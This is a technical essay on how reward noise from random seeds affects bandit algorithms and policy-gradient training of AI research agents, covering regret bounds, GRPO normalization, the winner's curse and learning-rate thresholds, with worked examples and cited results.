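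The most damaging gap is therefore one that the available experiments can only just detect, roughly σ√(K/T) for K choices and T experiments. A larger gap is soon obvious, and a much smaller one hardly matters. Losing that much in a fixed share of the experiments gives a total loss proportional to √(KT), and Koehler (2026) states in *Information-theoretic lower bounds* that no method can avoid a worst-case regret of this order. In the running example, with two choices and 1,000 experiments, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a worst-case regret of at least 6 points, at a gap of about 0.07.

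Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) showed that, with two choices, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues if the learner is given the best average reward and the gap between the two averages, but not which choice is better. A research agent rarely has this information, because the best achievable improvement is usually what it is trying to find out.

A method that minimizes regret is also a poor way to identify the best choice, because it soon stops running the alternatives. Suppose the agent runs A 876 times and B 124 times, as the Lai–Robbins formula suggests for 1,000 experiments. If it then picked the choice with the higher average, it would be wrong about once in 4,000 attempts. With an equal split, it would be wrong less than once in ten million attempts, but it would lose 250 points instead of 62.

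For research agents, the scores earned during training usually have little value in themselves. Researchers want a good final recipe, or a trained agent that proposes good experiments. Their goal is therefore closer to identification, though they can readily accept a choice that is nearly as good as the best. Policy-gradient training does not directly optimize for this goal, since it shifts probability toward whatever has scored well so far.

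### When choices share features

The sum over K choices treats every choice as unrelated to the others, so it would be impractically large for a language model that can propose a practically unlimited number of experiments. But research choices are often related. Ten different recipes that all use weight averaging provide evidence about weight averaging, and an agent that pools this evidence does not have to rank every pair of recipes.

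The linear bandit is the standard model of such pooling. It describes each research choice by d features and assumes that the true effect is a weighted sum of them:

μ(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + w_d x_d(a)

The features x₁(a) to x_d(a) are known, so only the weights w₁ to w_d have to be estimated. Every experiment helps to estimate them, which also helps to predict the effects of choices nobody has tried. About d × m well-chosen runs are enough to predict the effect of every choice as precisely as testing each of the K choices separately m times, which would take K × m runs.

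Suppose a recipe has ten optional changes, each of which can be on or off. Running each of the 1,024 combinations 49 times would take about 50,000 experiments. If the effects of the changes simply add up, the model has 11 weights, one for each change and one for the starting recipe. Then 11 × 49 = 539 experiments give the same precision for all 1,024 combinations as running each one 49 times.

Finding the best combination takes even fewer experiments, because the agent only needs to know whether each change helps or hurts. If every change raises or lowers the score by half a point, about 240 experiments are enough to find the best of the 1,024 combinations with 95% probability. Each experiment switches on about half of the ten changes, so it provides evidence about all ten at once.

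Even with pooling, it takes 98 experiments, 49 with a particular change and 49 without, to learn whether that change adds or subtracts half a point with a 5% error rate. Pooling reduces the total number of experiments because the same 98 also answer the other nine questions.

The model fails when changes interact. A higher learning rate may help with one optimizer and hurt with another, so neither change has a fixed effect. The agent can add a weight for each pair of changes, but this raises the number of weights from 11 to 56 and the number of experiments from 539 to 2,744. If every combination of changes can interact, the model needs 1,024 weights and pooling saves no experiments.

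Ignoring interactions is worse in one respect than ignoring shared features, because more runs average out noise but don't remove the error from a wrong model. If A is 0.5 points better than B, but the linear model underrates A by 0.3 and overrates B by 0.3, the model will rank B above A however many experiments the agent runs.

Pooling also depends on effects carrying over from one recipe to another. The optimizers that failed in the nanoGPT speedrun may still help in longer training, so evidence from one baseline can mislead an agent working on another. A truly new idea may also share few informative features with earlier proposals, in which case the agent has to test it almost from scratch.

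A language model's shared weights also pool evidence, but nobody specifies the features in advance. They may reflect similar wording instead of the cause of a success. The linear bandit shows how many experiments pooling could save if the model's features were right.

The effect-to-noise ratio still determines how many runs an agent needs to compare two choices or estimate the effect of one feature. The table gives the number of runs needed for each choice. The first three result columns allow a 5% chance of picking the worse choice, and the last is for a significance test at the 5% level with 80% power.

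| Δ/σ | Bretagnolle–Huber lower bound | Comparing averages | Lower bound if the gap is unknown (average) | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 1/3 (running example) | 15 | 49 | 95 | 142 |
| 1/10 | 161 | 542 | 1,060 | 1,570 |

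## How reward noise slows policy-gradient learning

The run counts in that table apply to methods that gather evidence before choosing a winner. A policy-gradient method instead updates the weights after every batch, however weak the evidence. Seed noise doesn't change the average update, but it makes each update less accurate. In the running example, estimating the gradient as accurately as without seed noise takes about ten times as many experiments.

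### What noise adds to the gradient estimate

Suppose the policy proposes G research choices from one prompt and runs each of them once. Write s for ∇θ log πθ(a), the direction that makes choice *a* more likely. The estimate of the policy gradient is

ĝ = (1/G) Σ (Rᵢ − b) sᵢ

where the baseline *b* is the policy's expected reward. Since R = μ(a) + ε, each term of the sum has two parts:

(R − b)s = (μ(a) − b)s + εs

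The second part averages to zero, because ε has mean zero for every choice and s depends only on the choice. The expected value of ĝ is therefore g, the same gradient that noise-free rewards would give. With extremely small steps, the noise would average out and the policy would improve along the same path as it would without noise.

The cost appears in the variance, which for a vector means the expected squared distance from its mean:

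Var(ĝ) = (1/G) · [ E‖(μ − b)s‖² − ‖g‖² + σ² E‖s‖² ]

The first two terms arise because the policy samples only some of the possible proposals, so they would remain even if every measurement were perfect. Seed noise adds the last term, σ²E‖s‖²/G.

To see how large that addition is, assume that ‖s‖² is unrelated to the squared advantage (μ − b)². Then E‖(μ − b)s‖² equals τ²E‖s‖², and noise multiplies the variance by

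((τ² + σ²)E‖s‖² − ‖g‖²) / (τ²E‖s‖² − ‖g‖²) ≈ (τ² + σ²) / τ² = 1/ρ

The slowdown factor is thus the inverse of reliability, or 2.5/0.25 = 10 in the running example. Because variance is proportional to 1/G, an update needs 1,280 experiments to be as precise as one based on 128 noise-free experiments. In Si and colleagues' nanoGPT setup, that would raise the compute for one update from about 400 GPU-hours to more than 4,000.

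The approximation is good when ‖g‖² is small compared with τ²E‖s‖². This is usually true when the policy has many distinct choices, because their directions s differ and largely cancel in the average. Otherwise the factor is larger than 1/ρ.

The assumption about ‖s‖² can also fail. Choices that the policy rarely makes tend to have a large ‖s‖², and they may also have unusually good or bad true effects. In that case, sampling alone produces a lot of variance, so noise adds relatively less. If the average of (μ − b)², weighted by ‖s‖², is twice τ², the factor falls from 10 to 5.5. If it is half τ², the factor rises to 19.

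The same noise term appears in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), where it comes from unrelated reward instead of random seeds. In one three-phase task in a three-dimensional game, the agent could look for a colored square in the first phase, collected apples for 30 seconds in the second, and had to pick out the same color in the third. The apples gave points unrelated to the search for the square. The variance of the first-phase gradient contains a term in which the variance of the apple points multiplies E‖s‖², just as σ² does above.

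When each apple was worth five points, the apple total had a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points. The right color earned 10 points and a wrong one earned 1, so guessing among four colors earned 3.25 on average. Seeing the square first was therefore worth 6.75 points, and the effect-to-noise ratio was 0.27, slightly below the running example's one third. None of the three standard agents learned to look for the square. When apples gave no reward, one of them did, provided it gave distant rewards nearly full weight.

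Hung and colleagues also held the average apple reward fixed and raised only its variance, and learning broke down. This is good evidence that variance alone can stop a policy gradient from working. They solved the task with a method that uses the agent's memory to credit the early search directly for the late reward, bypassing the apples. A research agent can't separate signal from noise this way, because its reward combines the true effect and the seed noise in a single number.

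### How much one update can gain

How far the extra variance slows learning depends on the gradient signal-to-noise ratio,

S = ‖g‖² / Var(ĝ)

which grows in proportion to the number of independent experiments in the batch. To turn S into progress, let J be the policy's expected reward and assume that J is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. An update with step size α then guarantees

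E[J(θ + αĝ)] − J(θ) ≥ α‖g‖² − (Lα²/2)(‖g‖² + Var(ĝ))

The first term is the gain from moving along the true gradient. The second limits how much the update can lose by moving too far. Noise enters only the second term, since it makes the update longer without improving its average direction. Replacing Var(ĝ) with ‖g‖²/S and choosing the best α gives a step of (1/L) · S/(1+S) and a guaranteed gain of

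(‖g‖²/2L) · S/(1+S)

An exact gradient would guarantee a gain of ‖g‖²/2L, so S/(1+S) is the fraction of that gain that remains with a noisy gradient. This fraction is close to 1 when S is large, but roughly S when S is well below 1, where progress falls in proportion to S. The table shows the effect of seed noise dividing S by ten, as in the running example.

| S without noise | S with noise | Share of gain without noise | Share of gain with noise | Slowdown per update |
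|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 99% | 91% | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 50% | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 9% | 5.5 times |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9% | 1% | 9.2 times |

So the same seed noise can reduce a policy's progress by almost nothing or by nearly nine tenths. Learning to avoid crashes belongs near the top of the table, and learning which working ideas are slightly better belongs near the bottom.

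These gains require a smaller step size as S falls. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding result for a fixed step size of 1 and L = 1, where the guaranteed gain is ½‖g‖²(1 − 1/S). It is zero at S = 1 and negative below that, so a step size that suits precise rewards can make the policy worse on average when rewards are noisy.

S can be calculated exactly for choices A and B from the running example. Suppose one weight sets the log-odds of choosing A over B and the policy currently picks each half the time. Then s is +½ for A and −½ for B, and the gradient is Δ/4 = 0.125. Without seed noise, every experiment would give this value, because a good result for A and a bad result for B push the weight equally far in the same direction. Seed noise therefore accounts for all the variance, which is σ²/4 = 0.56 per experiment, so S = G/36.

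| Experiments in the batch | S | Share of the noise-free gain | Chance that the update favors B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 10% | 37% |
| 36 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 98 | 2.7 | 73% | 5% |
| 128 | 3.6 | 78% | 3% |
| 360 | 10 | 91% | 0.1% |

A policy-gradient update from 98 experiments points the wrong way as often as a comparison of average scores picks the worse of two choices after 49 runs of each. The gradient gives no more information than that comparison, though a policy can make some progress before the comparison is reliable.

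Most research agents have more than two choices, which lowers S. If the policy picks uniformly among K unrelated choices, each with its own weight, S is about Gρ/(K − 1). With 128 experiments and a reliability of 0.10, S is 1.3 for 11 choices, and the update keeps 56% of the noise-free gain. With 101 choices, S falls to 0.13 and the update keeps 11%. When choices share features whose effects add up, the number of features replaces K − 1 in the formula. The pooling that reduced the number of experiments needed in the linear bandit therefore also helps a policy gradient, as long as the model's weights represent the right features.

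Smaller effects slow learning more than proportionally. If every true effect in the running example were half as large, ‖g‖² would fall to a quarter and L to a half, so the noise-free gain would halve, as would the total improvement available. S would also fall to about a quarter. When S is small, the policy would then need about four times as many updates to cover the same fraction of the distance to the best choice. Comparing two choices depends on (σ/Δ)² in the same way.

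### Published bounds on the signal-to-noise ratio

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, start from the same split of the reward into a mean and zero-mean noise. They study language-model agents that take several turns to solve puzzles, browse shops or write code. Their Theorem H.3 applies to one prompt with G independent attempts and an exact baseline, and it measures the ratio without squaring:

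√S ≤ √G · √(reward variance) / σ

They conclude that noise dominates the estimate when the reward variance is low relative to the noise. But they define reward variance as the variance of the *observed* rewards, which is τ² + σ² and so is never lower than σ². Their bound therefore never falls below √G. For a group of 128 equally good choices, the bound allows a ratio of 11.3, but the actual ratio is zero because the true gradient is zero.

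A small change to their proof makes the bound informative. The noise contributes nothing to the expected gradient, so the variance of true effects can replace the observed variance in the step that limits ‖g‖. The result is

√S ≤ √G · τ/σ

When A and B are equally likely, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. With 128 experiments, the original bound is 11.5 and the revised bound is 1.9, which equals the ratio in the table above. A policy with many distinct choices falls well below even the revised bound, because only one of the many directions its gradient could take is useful.

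Zhang and colleagues study a case without seed noise, in which models answer mathematics problems and a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Let p be the pass rate, the probability that the model solves a given problem, and N the number of attempts. Their Theorem 3.1 states that the ratio S is less than 4Np(1 − p) when p is below ¼ or above ¾ and N is at least 3. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 24 attempts, S is therefore below about 0.95.

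According to a notice dated 5 September 2025, the preprint contains an issue under investigation and its results may change. But this bound is easy to confirm. With an exact baseline, S is at most Np(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)², and (1 − 2p)² is greater than ¼ whenever p is in the stated range. Estimating the baseline from the other attempts only adds variance.

The ratio falls at extreme pass rates because the model rarely produces both a right and a wrong answer to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the model try each problem four to eight times and continue with that problem only if the results differ. They report that training reached its accuracy targets 3.3 times faster on average, though the notice leaves this figure in some doubt. The screen would not work on noisy experiment scores because even identical research choices almost never receive identical rewards.

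### Why the gradient gets noisier near an optimum

A policy that already makes good choices gets less information from each batch. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the noise-to-signal ratio (the inverse of S) exactly for controllers that steer simple physical systems. These controllers explore by adding normally distributed random variation to their actions. The paper analyzed REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, without a baseline. Across its examples, the ratio typically rose as the controller approached the optimum, and in some cases it grew without limit.

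In the simplest case, a linear system with a single action, the inverse ratio grows like the variance of the starting position divided by the variance of the exploration, once the starting variance is much larger. The best controller doesn't explore at all, so as training shrinks the exploration toward zero, the ratio grows without bound.

On a linear system controlled over 30 steps, gradient descent with the exact gradient converged smoothly, while two methods that estimated the gradient from samples began to oscillate near the optimum. On a system with quadratic dynamics, one inaccurate step near the optimum could make the policy collapse. A larger batch delayed the collapse, and the exact gradient prevented it, so estimation error caused the collapse.

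Unlike these controllers, language models that propose experiments choose among texts instead of continuous actions, and their training usually subtracts a baseline. Han and Yang note that an exact baseline can remove the unlimited growth in the linear case, but an inaccurate one may not. The noise in their work comes from the sampled actions and starting positions, and their rewards are exact. They leave open how the ratio relates to instability in general.

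The tendency nevertheless appears in the example of A and B, where the baseline is exact and the rewards are noisy. If the policy chooses A with probability p,

S = G · p(1 − p)Δ² / (σ² + (1 − 2p)²Δ²)

With 128 experiments, S falls from 3.6 at p = 0.5 to 0.62 at p = 0.95 and 0.13 at p = 0.99, because the policy rarely tries B and each batch then contains little evidence about which choice is better. Without seed noise, S would be 7.5 at p = 0.95 and 1.3 at p = 0.99.

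If A is the better choice, this does little harm at p = 0.95, where the policy is only 0.025 points below the best possible average. But S is also 0.62 when the policy chooses B 95% of the time, and the policy then has 0.475 points to gain. The gradient still points toward A on average, but it is too noisy to correct the mistake quickly.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

So far the update has used the plain advantage R − b. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a large group, this divisor is close to √(τ² + σ²), which is 1.58 points in the running example. Dividing by it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so S stays about the same and the slowdown factor is still 10. Within a single research problem, the division mainly changes the step size.

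Seed noise does shrink the expected update, however. Noise-free rewards would give a divisor of τ and an average update of g/τ. With seed noise, the average update is g/√(τ² + σ²), which is √ρ times as long, or 0.32 times in the running example. The total size of the update hardly changes, but noise makes up much more of it. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model does not shrink with the signal, so its influence relative to the signal roughly triples. Wang and colleagues observed a similar imbalance when they sorted prompts by reward variance. As the variance fell, the gradient from the rewards weakened while the gradient from the penalties stayed the same.

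Dividing by the standard deviation is most misleading when all the choices in a group are equally good. Suppose four such choices score +0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.2 points by chance. Their standard deviation is 0.16, and the advantages are +1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and −1.26. If the noise were ten times larger, the scores would be +2, −1, +1 and −2, but the advantages would be the same. GRPO thus makes a full-sized update from a group that contains no information about which choice is better.

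These updates have mean zero, but they do not cancel exactly. Wang and colleagues show that when such updates are independent, the expected squared distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of updates. After 100 updates, the weights have typically moved ten times as far as after one, without any improvement in the policy's proposals.

Their Proposition N.1 gives a lower limit on the variance of the GRPO estimate:

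Var(ĝ_GRPO) ≥ (1/G) · (σ² / reward variance) · E‖s‖²

They take this to mean that noise grows in proportion to 1/(reward variance), so that prompts with a small reward variance suffer disproportionately noisy updates. The inequality is correct if the divisor is the true standard deviation of the rewards. But here σ² is the variance of the noise in a single reward, and the reward variance again includes it. The factor in the middle is therefore

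σ² / (τ² + σ²) = 1 − ρ

which cannot exceed 1. It is 0.90 in the running example and rises to 1 when all the choices are equally good, an increase of only 11%. The noise would grow without limit if GRPO divided by τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, but nobody can observe τ directly. With the observed standard deviation as the divisor, the problem at low effect spread is that the signal disappears while the noise stays at full size.

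The same definition limits Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy of training only on the prompts with the highest reward variance. The remedy worked in their tests, raising a three-billion-parameter model's best success rate on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 17% to 38%. Sokoban gives the same reward whenever the agent makes the same moves, so differences in reward reflect real differences in play. With seed noise, this variance filter can select the wrong problems. A research problem with τ and σ both at 0.5 points has a reward variance of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.50. The running example has a reward variance of 2.5 and a reliability of 0.10, so the filter would rank it higher.

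Crashes can greatly increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. If 30% of the ideas in a nanoGPT batch crash and receive a reward of 0, while the rest earn about 0.307, the standard deviation is about 0.14, almost all of it due to crashes. An idea that raises the reward by 0.0017, like the best of the 50 from Claude Opus 4.5, then gains only 0.012 in advantage. Suppose the agent learns to avoid crashes, its ideas are about equally good, and seed noise in the loss is around 0.005. The standard deviation of the rewards drops to about 0.0005, so GRPO magnifies the remaining differences about 300 times more than before. The updates stay as large as they were when the agent was learning to avoid crashes, but they now consist mostly of seed noise.

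One response is to leave out the division. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (2026)* notes that some methods already do this, including RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group. Without the division, an update from equally good choices is proportional to σ, so it is small when the noise is small.

But the useless update is small only in absolute terms. In the running example, a group of equally good choices produces undivided advantages with a standard deviation of 1.50 points, compared with 1.58 for an ordinary group, so its update is only 5% smaller than a typical one. If researchers raise the step size so that the policy can learn from small true effects, they magnify the noise by the same factor. Adam, a widely used optimizer, does something similar automatically because it divides each weight's update by a running average of recent gradient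 sizes.

Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards can help when a batch covers several research problems, because the division also affects how much each problem counts. Suppose one problem has an effect spread of 3 points and seed noise of 0.5, while a second has the same noise but no real differences between its choices. With the division, both problems get updates of similar size. Without it, the second problem's updates are about a sixth as large as the first's. But if the second problem's seed noise were 3 points, its updates would be almost as large as the first's with or without the division. Giving such a problem less weight requires a separate estimate of the seed noise σ, which can't be obtained from a group in which every choice runs only once.

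## How lucky choices come to be reinforced

Seed noise averages out of the policy gradient over many updates, but lucky results can still have a lasting effect on a policy through selection and early commitment. Selecting the best score from a batch favors luck as well as merit. With early commitment, a policy shifts toward a lucky choice and tries the alternatives less often, so it gathers less of the evidence that would correct the mistake.

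### The best score in a batch

Suppose the agent in the running example tries 100 different research choices once each. Their scores have a standard deviation of 1.58 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score should be about 4.0 points above average. With a reliability of 0.10, only 0.4 of those points come from the true effect. The other 3.6 are luck and will disappear when the agent reruns the choice with new seeds. The top-scoring choice also has a one-in-five chance of being worse than the average choice.

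This is the winner's curse, named for auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. Larger batches make it worse, as the table shows. All figures are averages, in points above the average proposal.

| Choices, each run once | Top score | True effect of the top scorer | Best true effect in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
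| 1,000 | 5.1 | 0.51 | 1.62 |

Running 1,000 experiments instead of 100 raises the top score by more than a point, but raises the true effect behind that score by only about a tenth of a point.

If the choices are unrelated and each has run once, it is reasonable to pick the top scorer, because it has the highest expected true effect. But it is a mistake to take its score as the size of that effect. If an agent records a gain of 4.0 points and builds on it, its baseline score is inflated by luck, and a real improvement of half a point will then look like a failure.

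### Why rewarding only the winner is worse

Some methods keep only the best result of a batch, or train the model only on the proposal that produced it. Discarding the other results matters most when the agent has tried the same choice several times or when choices share features.

Suppose the 100 experiments are 50 runs of A and 50 runs of B, where A is better by half a point. Comparing the averages picks A about 95% of the time, but the single highest score comes from A only about 70% of the time. With ten times as many runs, comparing the averages is almost never wrong, but the highest score still comes from A only about 75% of the time. The highest score depends on the few most extreme results, so more runs do little to average out the luck.

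Selecting the highest score also favors noisy choices, because they produce more extreme scores. If B's seed noise were 3 points and A's still 1.5, B would have the highest score about 98% of the time despite its lower true effect. Comparing averages would still pick A 85% of the time. An agent trained only on winners could therefore learn to propose unstable recipes.

A policy gradient weights every result by its advantage. In a batch of 100, the top scorer receives about 6% of the total positive weight on average, compared with 100% under a rule that rewards only the top scorer. Unlucky runs of B also count against B, so they tend to cancel the lucky ones. This makes a policy gradient much less exposed to the winner's curse, but it also determines which choices the agent will try next, which creates the second problem.

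### How far one result can move a policy

Consider a policy with one adjustable number for each choice, θ(A) and θ(B). A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(A) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

The difference θ(A) − θ(B) is the log-odds of choosing A over B. To keep the arithmetic simple, measure rewards in units of the seed noise σ, so that the gap Δ is one third, and set the baseline to the policy's average reward. If the agent runs B and gets reward R, the log-odds of B rise by

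2η · (1 − π(B)) · (R − b)

where η is the learning rate, the step size that earlier formulas called α.

Suppose the policy starts at 50/50 and its first run of B scores two standard deviations above the baseline. About one run of B in 66 is that lucky. The log-odds of B rise by 2η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1, the probability of B rises from 50% to 88%, so the agent will now run A in only about one in eight experiments. At a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of B rises only to 55%.

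Later results should pull the policy back, because the average update favors A. At 50/50, each experiment moves the log-odds toward A by η/6 on average, but seed noise adds a random movement with a standard deviation of η. After n experiments, the drift totals nη/6 and the random movement is typically about η√n. The two are equal at n = 36, the same number of experiments that gave a gradient signal-to-noise ratio of 1.

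The learning rate does not change this number, but it determines how far the policy can move in the meantime. After 36 experiments, the random walk has a typical size of 6η. At a learning rate of 0.1 that is 0.6, which raises the probability of B from 50% to about 65%. At a learning rate of 1 it is 6, which corresponds to a probability above 99%. The policy will rarely move that far, because the steps shrink as it approaches certainty, but it can strongly favor B long before the drift exceeds the random walk.

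The drift also weakens once the policy is committed, because it is proportional to π(A)π(B). When A has a probability of 1%, the drift is 25 times weaker than at 50/50. If the policy followed the average gradient exactly, returning from 1% to 50% would take 162/η experiments, and returning from 0.1% would take about 1,520/η.

How likely is such a detour? With normally distributed noise and an exact baseline, a standard martingale argument gives

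P(B ever reaches probability q) ≤ ((1 − q)/q)^(Δ/η)

The table applies this bound to the running example. The bound is close to the actual probability when the steps are small.

| Learning rate η | B after one lucky result | B ever reaches 90% | B ever reaches 99% | B ever reaches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | below 0.1% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 1/3 | 66% | at most 11% | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
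| 1 | 88% | at most 48% | at most 22% | at most 10% |

### Commitment without noisy rewards

A policy can settle on the wrong choice even when every reward is exact, because it samples its choices at random. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) demonstrates this with two choices whose rewards are always 1 and 0. The experiment used the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to account for how strongly the weights affect the policy. The baseline was −1, below both rewards, so each choice became more likely whenever the policy tried it. In 100 runs of 200 steps each, the share that ended up on the worse choice rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased.

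Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. To show that variance does not explain it, they compared two baselines that give gradient estimates with equal variance, one set 0.5 above the minimum-variance baseline and the other 0.5 below. On a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best choice, but some runs with the lower baseline settled on the second best. When the baseline is high, a mediocre reward makes the choice that earned it less likely, so the policy tries the alternatives more often. They also proved that the minimum-variance baseline can lead to permanent failure on a problem where a baseline with higher variance always succeeds. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio therefore does not fully determine whether a policy will learn.

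Crashes can give a research agent a low baseline of this kind. In the earlier nanoGPT example, where 30% of the ideas in a batch crash, every idea that runs scores above the baseline and has a GRPO advantage of about +0.65. Even an unusually good idea gets an advantage only about 0.01 higher. Early in training, which working ideas become more likely therefore depends mostly on which ones the agent happened to propose.

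Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, defined an algorithm's committal rate, which measures how quickly it commits to a choice it keeps drawing. If the policy draws the same choice *a* at every step, the rate is the largest exponent κ for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ as the number of steps t grows. The ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of 1, and the natural policy gradient has an infinite one. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best choice only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse choice.

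The dividing line is 1 because the sum of 1/t grows without limit, while the sum of 1/t^p stays finite for any p above 1. Suppose the policy keeps drawing B, each run earns an advantage of 1, and the learning rate is 1. Under the ordinary gradient, the probability of A falls to about 1/(2t), so the policy always has another chance to try A. Under the natural gradient, the probability falls exponentially. After 20 runs of B in a row, the expected number of future runs of A is about three billionths.

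The theory also implies that, without outside information about which choice is best, an algorithm can either be guaranteed to reach the best choice or converge faster than 1/t, but not both. Mei and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why practical methods such as PPO, a widely used algorithm that resembles the natural policy gradient, succeed with some random seeds and fail with others. Their remedy is to train several policies independently and keep the best. With noisy research rewards, this brings back the winner's curse unless researchers evaluate the finished policies on fresh runs. Their proofs assume rewards without noise and leave the noisy case open.

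### Certain to succeed, but not soon

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the ordinary softmax policy gradient converges to the best choice with probability 1 even when rewards are noisy, if the learning rate is small enough. Their limit on the learning rate is proportional to Δ²/K^1.5 for K choices. The proof relies on the shrinking steps described above. As the policy nears certainty, both its progress and its random movements get smaller, so the learning rate can stay constant.

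*Small steps no more* (2025) removed the limit by proving that the policy converges to the best choice with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided that no two choices have the same true effect. The proof first shows that the policy can't keep drawing the same choice forever, because the probability of the others never shrinks fast enough. At least two choices must therefore recur infinitely often, and the proof then shows that the drift eventually lifts the best one above the rest.

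The same paper's simulations show how little this guarantees in practice. They used four choices with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and a noise of 0.1. The effect-to-noise ratio for the top two was 1.5, more than four times that of the running example. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from the best choice at a learning rate of 100, and three in ten were at 1,000. These runs had become stuck with nearly all their probability on a worse choice.

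The theorem and the stuck runs are compatible because the sum of 1/t grows without limit but extremely slowly. In the example where the policy keeps drawing B with an advantage of 1, it is expected to run A about once between experiments 1,000 and 10,000 and about once more between 10,000 and 100,000. The policy is certain to run A again, but the wait for each further run is about ten times as long as the one before. For the nanoGPT agent, a million experiments would take more than three million GPU-hours.

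A policy that starts badly can plateau for a long time even with a small learning rate. Mei and colleagues proved that on some problems, the policy remains little better than the second-best choice for a time inversely proportional to the best choice's starting probability. They also simulated ten choices with a noise standard deviation of 1, giving the best choice a starting probability of 2% or 3%. The policy found it only after a long period of little progress.

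In those simulations, using the average past reward as the baseline made the plateau longer. The policy had mostly drawn one mediocre choice, so the baseline settled near that choice's reward. When the policy did try the best choice, the advantage was only the small gap between the two choices' rewards. This is compatible with Chung and colleagues' finding that a low baseline is dangerous, which concerns an earlier stage of training. A low baseline makes the policy more likely to get stuck on a poor choice, and once the baseline has adapted to that choice, escaping is harder.

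### How small the learning rate has to be

Convergence theorems describe only the policy's eventual behavior, whereas regret measures how much reward it loses while it learns. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found a sharp threshold in the learning rate η when there are two choices. If η is slightly below the gap Δ, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of experiments T. If η is above Δ, there are problems on which regret grows roughly as T^(1 − Δ/η).

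The bound on detours explains why the threshold lies at Δ. Each time the probability of A falls by another factor of ten, the return takes about ten times as long. At η = Δ, a detour that deep is also about ten times less likely, so rare long detours add as much to the average loss as common short ones. Above the threshold, the likelihood falls more slowly than the length grows, so the longest detours account for most of the average loss. In the running example, the threshold is one third, and with a learning rate of 1, regret can grow as T^(2/3).

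Baudry and colleagues tested this with rewards of +1 or −1 and a gap of 0.1, so the effect-to-noise ratio was about 0.1. They trained 10,000 policies at each learning rate and counted how many lost more reward than a policy that chose at random.

| Learning rate | Failed after 5,000 experiments | Failed after 20,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Δ/2 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| Δ | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 2Δ | 7.6% | 3.6% |
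| 5Δ | 19.9% | 15.5% |

Running four times as long eliminated more than nine tenths of the failures at half the gap, but fewer than half of those at five times the gap. By comparison, running each choice 542 times and picking the one with the higher average would give the wrong choice only 5% of the time.

With ten choices, the final losses formed two separate groups. Some policies found the best choice and lost little, while others barely tried it and lost a lot. At the highest learning rate, about 30% of the policies were in the second group. An average learning curve would hide this split, and a researcher who trained only one agent could not tell from its curve alone which group it was in.

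The threshold for two choices depends on the gap, which researchers don't know in advance. Baudry and colleagues show that a learning rate of √(ln T / T) keeps regret at or below the order of √(T ln T) without this knowledge. For 1,000 experiments in the running example, this rate is 0.083. Such a safe rate can still be useful with two choices, since a policy following the average gradient would reach a 90% probability of A in about 240 experiments, compared with about 60 at the threshold.

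More choices make the problem considerably harder. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, approximated the policy's movement as a continuous random process. He showed that with k choices and n experiments, regret is at most of order

k · log k · log n / η

as long as η ≤ Δ²/(8 log(2n²)), where Δ is now the gap between the best and second-best choices. Because η itself must be of order Δ²/log n, the bound grows as 1/Δ², while the best possible regret grows only as 1/Δ.

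The square in this condition comes from a feature of the gradient that is absent with two choices. Suppose A has a probability of 10% and B has 30%, while the remaining 60% is spread over choices that are 1.5 points worse than A. The expected update to each θ is the learning rate times the choice's probability times its lead over the policy's average. A leads the average by 0.70 in units of σ, and B leads it by 0.37, so the expected updates are

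A: 0.10 × 0.70 × η = 0.07η

B: 0.30 × 0.37 × η = 0.11η

B's probability rises more than A's even though A is better. As the policy learns to avoid the bad choices, most of the probability they lose goes to whichever good choice was already more likely. In this situation, the exact gradient widens a lead that B gained by luck.

Lattimore used this effect to prove a lower bound. He considered two good choices separated by a small gap Δ, and a group of much worse ones whose number grows with the logarithm of n. If the learning rate is larger than a constant times Δ², regret grows in proportion to nΔ, so the policy loses a fixed fraction of the gap in each experiment. By the time the policy has abandoned the bad choices, it has put nearly all its probability on one of the two good ones, largely at random. His simulations suggest that three choices are too few to produce this failure.

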